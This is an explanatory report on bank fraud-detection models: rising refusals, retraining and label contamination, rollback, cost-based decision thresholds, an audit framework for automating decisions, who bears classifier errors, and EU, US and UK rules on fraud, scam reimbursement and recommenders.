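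A surge in refusals can also mean that the bank is under attack. If thieves test 50,000 stolen cards and the bank approves everything above the cap, it lets almost all of them through. Asking for a passcode is safer, because it takes an honest customer only a few seconds and stops a thief who has only the card details. A passcode doesn't stop a scam, because the victim will enter it.

The bank can also have investigators or a simple rule handle unfamiliar payments. Finding these payments requires a separate check, because a model can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data. The check might flag missing fields, new merchant types or amounts outside the tested range.

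Investigators may not have time to check every unfamiliar payment. If 0.5% of a million payments are unfamiliar, there are 5,000 to check, while Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a capacity of 100 cards a day. Investigators may also know no more than the model about a new kind of merchant. A rule that approves payments up to €100 and requires a passcode for larger ones can handle any number of payments, but thieves can discover the limit and stay below it. Under both approaches, honest people with unusual habits, such as recent immigrants and frequent travellers, face more checks than others.

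When a recommender has no data about a user, it could fall back on a list chosen by editors. A list of the most-watched videos is easier to produce but may be unsuitable if the user is a child.

### Retraining and rolling back

Retraining on recent data can correct for new habits and new fraud if the labels are right. Suppose a new scam accounts for 100 of last month's 1,000 payments to one kind of merchant, and only 20 victims have noticed so far. A model retrained today will learn that 2% of these payments are fraudulent when the true share is 10%. Leaving out the latest two months avoids the wrong labels, but then the model learns nothing about the scam.

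The old model's decisions can contaminate the labels too. In the earlier example of a bank that released a few declined payments to check them, about 720 of the 900 payments it declined in a week were legitimate. If the bank records all 900 as fraud because the model declined them, the next model will learn to refuse the same honest customers with more confidence. The bank should keep confirmed fraud separate from suspected fraud, and compare the old and new models on confirmed cases from several periods, because criminals sometimes return to old methods.

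The quickest remedy for a faulty update is to roll back to the previous model. To do this, the operator has to keep the old model, its thresholds and the code that calculates its inputs. The operator also needs to decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. Labels arrive too late, so the trigger has to be something it can measure immediately, such as a doubling of refusals within an hour. Drift alarms and error estimates such as PRODEM's can help, despite the weaknesses described earlier.

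Rolling back to the previous model may not help if customers or criminals have changed, because that model is even more out of date than the current one. It also doesn't undo what has already happened. Users of X, for example, kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

### Setting thresholds from costs

A bank can work out its thresholds from the cost of each error. Suppose a missed fraud costs £120 and a false decline costs £30 in lost business and inconvenience. A review costs £3 and always gives the right answer. For a payment with probability $p$ of being fraudulent, the expected costs are

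$$\text{approve: } 120p \qquad \text{review: } 3 \qquad \text{decline: } 30(1-p)$$

Approving a payment is cheapest when $p$ is below 2.5%, declining is cheapest above 90%, and reviewing is cheapest in between. A bank with no reviewers would decline payments with $p$ above 20%. The table applies these thresholds to 100,000 payments.

| Probability of fraud | Payments | Frauds | Cost of approving one | Cost of reviewing one | Cost of declining one | Cheapest action |
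|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 98,000 | 49 | £0.06 | £3 | £29.99 | Approve |
| 5% | 1,600 | 80 | £6 | £3 | £28.50 | Review |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | £48 | £3 | £18 | Review |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | £114 | £3 | £1.50 | Decline |

The cheapest policy costs £11,730 and requires 1,900 reviews. If the bank has time for only 500, it should use them where they save the most. Reviewing a 40% payment saves £15, because the next cheapest action is to decline it, which costs £18. Reviewing a 5% payment saves only £3. The bank should review all 300 of the 40% payments and 200 of the 5% payments, and approve the other 1,400. This raises the total cost to £15,930. Reviewing the 500 highest-scoring payments instead would waste 100 reviews on payments that are cheaper to decline.

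Now suppose fraud falls to a tenth of its former level, while honest payments stay the same. The fraud probabilities in the three riskier groups drop from 5%, 40% and 95% to about 0.5%, 6% and 66%. The bank should now approve the 0.5% group, review the other two, and decline nothing automatically. If it uses the old scores and thresholds, it will spend about £4,600 reviewing the 0.5% group to stop eight frauds worth £960. It will also keep declining the riskiest group, a third of which is now honest.

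The thresholds depend on how well investigators detect fraud. If they miss a fifth of the frauds they check, reviewing becomes worthwhile at a fraud probability of 3.1% instead of 2.5%, and declining becomes cheaper than reviewing at 50% instead of 90%.

### When fresh audits justify automation

All these calculations require probabilities that are still correct today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a test for whether a bank has enough recent evidence to let a model act alone. The model's scores divide payments into three groups: approve, review and block. The bank also has people audit a random share of the payments that the model would handle automatically. It may automate an action only if

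$$U + L\,\bar g \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the bank will accept, $U$ is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from past audits, and $\bar g$ is the average age of those audits. $L$ is the bank's assumption about how fast the error rate could have risen since then.

Strict limits on the error rate require many audits. For a single test with a 5% chance of a wrong authorisation, a bank needs 149 audits to support a limit of 2% and 2,995 to support one of 0.1%, even if it finds no errors.

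Deng tested the framework on public datasets, including the IEEE-CIS payments that Ozechi used. On one day, the bank would have had 6,643 usable audits with 85 errors and an average age of 15 days. The upper estimate of the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the model could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Of those approved, 1.48% were fraudulent. The decision assumed that the error rate had not changed since the audits. If it could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the same evidence would not have justified automatic approval at that threshold.

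The table shows the average share of cases that the model could handle alone. ULB is a set of European card payments made over two days, and Elliptic++ here means Bitcoin transactions rather than addresses.

| Assumed rise in the error rate per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS (days) | ULB (hours) | Elliptic++ (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 67% | 81% |
| 1% | 53% | 41% | 74% |
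| 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result therefore depends mostly on an assumption that the bank can't check in time. Deng proves that this is unavoidable, because the same past audits and current scores are compatible with none of today's approved payments being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent. Past data didn't provide a useful value for $L$ either, because the audits were too sparse. In a simulation where the error rate had risen above the limit, assuming no rise led to unsafe authorisations up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most 4.06% with the correct allowance.

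On the two card datasets, the evidence never justified automatic blocking under a rule that at most 5% of blocked payments could be legitimate. This is probably because few payments had high scores, which limited the number of audits. A bank that applied the same standard would need people to review its riskiest payments, at least until it had collected more evidence.

Raising the audit rate reduces the work only up to a point. On IEEE-CIS, with labels arriving after three days, people had to check 27% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23% when it was 10%, and 38% when it was 30%. More audits leave fewer payments in the review group, but eventually the audits themselves take up the time that automation was meant to save. Even 23% is far more than investigators who phone cardholders could manage. On ULB, people had to check 46% of payments on average, and every payment in at least 5%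 of hours.

Deng simulated the audits and the delays, so the study doesn't show how real investigators would perform. The limit applies to the number of frauds, not their value. The framework's main use may be to make a bank state how much change it assumes.

### Who bears the errors

The threshold depends on whose costs the bank counts. In the example above, £30 is the combined cost of a false decline to the bank and the customer. If the bank counts only its own share, say £5, and has no reviewers, it will decline payments with a fraud probability above 4% instead of 20%. It will refuse 1,520 honest customers in the 5% group to stop 80 frauds. That prevents £9,600 of fraud at a total cost of £45,600, of which customers bear £38,000.

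Freezing an account can do more harm than refusing a single payment. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a money mule, someone who passes on stolen funds, and a classifier finds 80% of these accounts while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the others. Among a million accounts, it flags 800 mules and about 2,000 honest customers. The bank's policy determines how much harm the model's 2,000 errors do. Honest customers may be unable to pay their rent if the bank freezes every flagged account for two weeks instead of holding one transfer for an hour.

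Since October 2024, a UK rule has required payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the share of losses firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%, so victims still bore about a third. The share varied widely between firms, from 21% to 94%.

Part of that range comes from differences in how firms record scams and how many of their customers' scams the rule covers. But firms also apply the rule differently. One rejected more than a quarter of cases because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that exception. The same classifier error can therefore lead to different losses. If a classifier misses a £5,000 scam, the victim loses £100 at a bank that refunds all but a £100 excess, but the full £5,000 at a bank that refuses a refund because the customer ignored a warning.

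Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, also vary by firm. They amounted to 1% to 2% of scam claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four firms. These four had not joined the voluntary refund scheme that preceded the rule.

Official figures can look better than this because they leave out claims that firms reject as ineligible. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back 88% of the money lost to reimbursable scams in the first 18 months, but only 301,500 of their about 438,300 claims were in scope.

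Elsewhere in Europe, customers bear most of the losses from transfer fraud. In Ireland, authorised scams caused €74.8 million in losses and made up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. The Irish central bank wants firms to do more to prevent victims from having to bear the losses.

There is less evidence on honest customers whose payments banks delay or refuse. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments harder, mainly those to crypto exchanges, international payments and those by potentially vulnerable customers. It found little evidence of wider harm, and the use of fast bank transfers kept growing. But total use can grow while banks refuse more legitimate payments from a small group of customers.

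Once a recommender has shown a child harmful content, such as the material that contributed to Molly Russell's death, nobody can reverse that exposure. If the model correctly predicts that a teenager will watch such content, the harm comes from the company's decision to rank by that prediction and to apply the same ranking to children.

### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. One high-risk category is AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

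The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, as with a tool that spots forged income statements in loan applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) emphasises that the exception is narrow, but the draft is fairly generous in also allowing the system's output to feed into a credit assessment. A bank could therefore refuse someone a loan partly because of a fraud score from a system that never had to meet the high-risk requirements.

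Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, but most are outside the category anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness. Ordinary card-fraud classifiers are outside it for the same reason. This part of the Act therefore doesn't protect people whose bank wrongly blocks a payment or account. EU data-protection law may help them, since it gives people some rights to contest significant decisions made by software alone.

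The requirements for credit systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Recommenders come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which can include online shops. Such a platform must assess the risks it creates, including those to minors and to mental health, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must consider how its recommender contributes to these risks and take reasonable measures in response, such as testing and changing the recommender.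 Independent auditors check compliance once a year. The platform must also offer users at least one ranking that isn't based on profiling them.

The Act gives people a way to appeal if a platform removes or demotes their posts or suspends their account. It has no equivalent procedure for someone who objects to what the feed showed them, although they can complain to a regulator that the platform broke the law. It also doesn't limit the amount of harmful content a recommender may show a child to a specific number. Smaller platforms are exempt from the annual assessments and audits.

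The Commission is also pursuing platforms over financial scams. In December 2026, it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Better controls on these platforms could stop some scams before a payment reaches a bank's classifier.

### US guidance and UK reimbursement

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new Federal Reserve guidance recommends several of the measures described above. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They should also compare its outputs with real outcomes, watch for changes in products, clients and markets, and apply the same principles to models they buy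 from vendors.

This guidance isn't binding. Under it, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple hand-written rules, so it doesn't cover the rules a bank falls back on when its model fails. It's unclear how the generative AI exclusion applies to a payment foundation model that learned by predicting the next payment but returns only a fraud score. The guidance describes risks mainly from the bank's perspective and contains no procedure for customers to appeal.

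The UK's reimbursement rule makes firms pay for many of the scams they miss, rather than telling them how to test their models. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half of the refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024) set the maximum at £85,000 per claim, down from a planned £415,000. Frontier Economics found that this covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full. The rule excludes payments to crypto exchanges, international transfers and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

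Frontier Economics estimates that losses to scams paid by fast bank transfer fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms' costs for prevention and administration rose by £44 million to £56 million. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show a rise, partly because they include older scams whose claims closed that year, whereas Frontier Economics counts scams by the date they happened.

Frontier Economics' estimate may be too favourable, because some victims hadn't yet reported their losses when it collected the data in December 2025. The rule took effect for all firms at once, so there was no comparison group. Losses fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand. The rule may have given those firms a reason to improve, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance.

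According to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator planned a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the refund rule and intends to propose ways to make firms apply it more consistently. The rule requires banks to refund scam victims but not to compensate customers whose genuine payments they refuse. This gives banks a reason to refuse payments at a lower fraud score.
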